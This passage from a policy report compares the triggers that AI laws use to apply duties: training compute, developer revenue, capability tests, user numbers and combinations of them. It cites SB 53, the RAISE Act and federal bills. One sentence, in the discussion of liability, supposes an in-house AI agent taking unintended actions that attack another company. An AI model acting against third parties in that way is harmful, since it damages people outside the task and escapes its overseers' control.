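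Progress in algorithms makes compute thresholds a weaker filter by reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If that amount fell by a factor of four each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 in 20 months. A model could then have that ability while staying well below the American threshold.

Using extra compute to answer requests creates another gap. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in the compute used to answer a request improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in its training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations that gets 10,000 times the usual compute per request could therefore perform almost as well as one trained with 10^27.

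Extra computing helps most with tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and many methods stop improving after a point. It is also expensive, which restricts who can use it. Ord notes that if each task takes 100 times as much computing, the same processors can handle only 1% as many tasks. A model may therefore be most capable when it serves the fewest people, so a user threshold would fail to cover this case too.

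A law could count the computing used to run a model, but it would then regulate the model's use as well as the model itself. Ord suggests a lower training threshold, such as 10^24, for models trained to benefit from extra computing. This would cover more dangerous cases but make the rule harder to apply. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) describes other ways to stay below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones, but still considers compute useful for preliminary screening.

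The American threshold may already have missed an important model. Ord wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's deep research system might well outperform one trained with 10^26 operations, even though it was technically below that figure.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require transparency reports for models below their training-compute threshold, however good those models are at hacking. To classify a model, a reviewer would need to know its training compute, including the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the law counts. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would cover many models that the American one misses, along with some weaker ones.

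Transformer's argument for compute relied partly on the observation that the most capable language models had consistently used the most training compute. Better algorithms and extra computing at the time of use make that a less safe basis for a law. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, still see a reason to keep some compute threshold, because if two models get the same computing at the time of use, the one with more training compute tends to perform better.

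The threshold has to change as the technology does. Arnold and Bernardo think updating may be the most important part of an AI policy, and they recommend regular reviews and a clause that limits future changes. The summary from Trahan's office says the July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds, but doesn't mention lowering them. Raising the threshold would help if models just above 10^26 proved harmless, but covering dangerous models below it would require lowering it.

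For the first stage of a two-stage system, it is safer to set the threshold too low than too high, because some unnecessary tests are better than letting a dangerous model through untested. Lawmakers could reduce the number of unnecessary tests with the exemptions that Arnold and Bernardo suggest, for example for a model that has not added to a specific risk after months of use.

### The size of the developer

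SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A company can easily establish its revenue before it trains a model, and the threshold protects the developers least able to pay for compliance. The July FRONTIER Act would have combined revenue with spending on AI development over the preceding 36 months. A "large" developer would have had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, and a "very large" one would have had revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion.

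The two approaches can give opposite results. Each hypothetical developer in the table has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | AI development spending over 36 months | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | $20 billion | $40 billion | Large | Very large |
| Growing AI company | $300 million | $2 billion | Not large | Large |
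| Research company that sells nothing | None | $5 billion | Not large | Not large |
| Retail group with one frontier model | $80 billion | $600 million | Large | Not large |

The spending test separates AI companies from large businesses that are only trying out AI, but the July version still required a minimum revenue. A research company with rich investors and no products would escape the heavier duties under both approaches. Because the state duties on internal use also apply only to large developers, such a company could use a powerful model in-house without sending quarterly summaries. A drafter could close this gap by applying the heavier duties to any developer that meets either the spending test or the revenue test.

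Trahan issued a summary of an updated version of the bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on several frontier AI matters, but Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill does not override stronger state laws. The bill's tiers may have changed too, so anyone citing them should check the revised text.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against using general measures of company size, such as the number of employees. They point to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built influential models, and note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also seem small by conventional measures. Size is better evidence of what a company can afford than of what its model can do, so it is a reasonable basis for deciding how many audits to require but a poor one for deciding whether a dangerous model should be tested.

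### Direct tests of capability

A test for dangerous abilities measures the risk more directly than compute or revenue. If lawmakers fear that a model could help attackers break into power stations, they can ask how well it does on simulated power networks. But someone has to run the test before anyone knows whether the duty applies.

Requiring every developer to test every model would put thousands of harmless models through expensive evaluations. But if developers decide for themselves which models to test, they may overlook a dangerous one or choose not to look. Bommasani and colleagues warn, based on experience with an earlier AI policy in New York, that rules may fail when companies alone decide whether they are covered.

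Among the federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act draft assigns testing to government evaluators, while the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organisations. The July FRONTIER Act would require only very large developers to hire one, so a smaller company with a dangerous model might be the only party to test it.

A law could require a cheap preliminary test from any developer whose model exceeds a low compute threshold or matches a named public model on a standard benchmark. An independent body would then run the expensive tests on models that scored high on it. The benchmark condition would help catch efficient models that fall below the compute threshold. Transformer mentions that versions of SB 1047 included a similar condition, covering models as capable as those above the bill's compute threshold.

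Test results are uncertain, however. If a model succeeds at an attack in one attempt out of 20 on average, there is a 36% chance that it will fail 20 test attempts in a row. A million users would soon find out that it can succeed. Results also depend on the tools and computing that testers give the model, so a low score may only mean that they gave it too little. A law should specify the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget, and require testers to use the most powerful configuration that users or employees will have.

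A test at the end of training may be early enough for a public release but too late for in-house use if staff are already using earlier versions. To cover in-house use, the developer would also have to test the model at intervals during training. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by letting CAISI, a federal AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

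### Comparing the triggers

Bommasani and colleagues compare thresholds by when a developer can determine them, how easily it can measure them and whether outsiders can verify them. The table compares the main triggers on these criteria and lists the harms each trigger fits best.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | Ease of measurement | Outside checks | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outside access | Before release | Easy, except in boundary cases | Possible with account records and contracts | Harm to customers; misuse by outsiders |
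| Reach | Usually after release | Moderate for hosted services; unreliable for downloadable weights | Partial | Consumer and social harms |
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Fairly easy, but harder when developers reuse models or use AI-generated data | Possible with the cloud provider's help | Dangers from advanced models, but only roughly |
| Developer size | Before training | Easy | Possible with audited accounts | Ability to pay for compliance |
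| Capability tests | During or after training | Difficult | Possible with access to the model | Misuse and loss of control |

The triggers that a developer can determine early tend to match the risk poorly, and better ones come later or take more work to measure. Bommasani and colleagues consider capability tests and observed impact promising triggers that still need better methods and data. They advise against using compute as the only trigger.

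SB 53, which California enacted three months after their study, combines compute with revenue, the two kinds of measure they had the most reservations about. This lets a company work out its duties before it trains a model, but neither figure shows whether the model is dangerous or how many people use it.

### Combining triggers

Lawmakers can apply a duty only when a developer meets two conditions, such as high compute and high revenue, or when it meets either one. Requiring both covers fewer companies and costs less, but a developer can avoid the duty by staying below either threshold. Requiring only one covers more of the risk, but also more harmless models.

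Even a rule of the second kind can miss models that fall just short of both conditions. Suppose heavy duties apply when a model has more than a million users, or when each user's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is at least one in 100,000. A model with 900,000 users and a chance of one in 200,000 per user would avoid the heavy duties, yet the formula at the start puts its yearly chance of at least one catastrophe at about 99%. A model with 50 users and a chance of one in 100,000 per user would face them, although its yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is only 0.05%.

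A sliding scale would fit the formula better. The law could define low, medium and high capability levels and set a lower user threshold for each higher level, with duties at the high level applying regardless of user numbers. Because nobody can measure p directly, regulators would have to choose the levels by judgement, and companies would argue about borderline scores.

| Combination | Harms it would miss |
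|---|---|
| High compute, then capability tests, as Heim and Koessler propose | Dangers from efficient or small specialised models; social harms from popular but ordinary ones |
| High compute and high revenue, as in SB 53's heavier duties | Harms from efficient models; risks at well-funded developers with little revenue |
| High compute and many users | Accidents in-house; misuse of dangerous models by a small group |
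| Public release and high capability or compute, as for Meta's preparedness reports | Accidents before release; misuse during a limited release |
| High capability or many users | Catastrophes from models just below both thresholds |
| A separate trigger for each duty | Harms spread across many small services; misuse of altered copies |

The last combination uses different measures for different harms. Capability could determine when a developer must protect the weights and test for catastrophic risks, including before broad internal use. The developer could have to publish documentation once it has its first outside user, and undergo audits of social effects once it reaches a set number of users. Revenue would affect only how much of the cost the company pays. This system would be complex, since a developer would have to track several figures and might have to report to several authorities.

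Any fixed list of triggers will miss some models, so lawmakers may want a way to add them. Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel can alert the authorities to a model that may pose systemic risk even if it is below the quantitative thresholds. Liability can also cover models that the triggers miss, because it depends on the harm itself. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which could cover an in-house agent that attacks another company. But liability pays out only after the damage, and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns.

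Separate triggers would still leave a gap that is hard to close. Suppose 100 companies each run a chatbot on the same downloaded model, and each has 400,000 users. If the model favours one political party, it could influence 40 million people, although no company comes near the threshold of 45 million users, or even one million. Adding up users by model, as Röttger and colleagues propose, would reveal the total if small companies had to report their numbers. The regulator would then have to assign the audit either to the developer, which may not control any of the chatbots, or to the 100 small companies, which may not be able to afford it.
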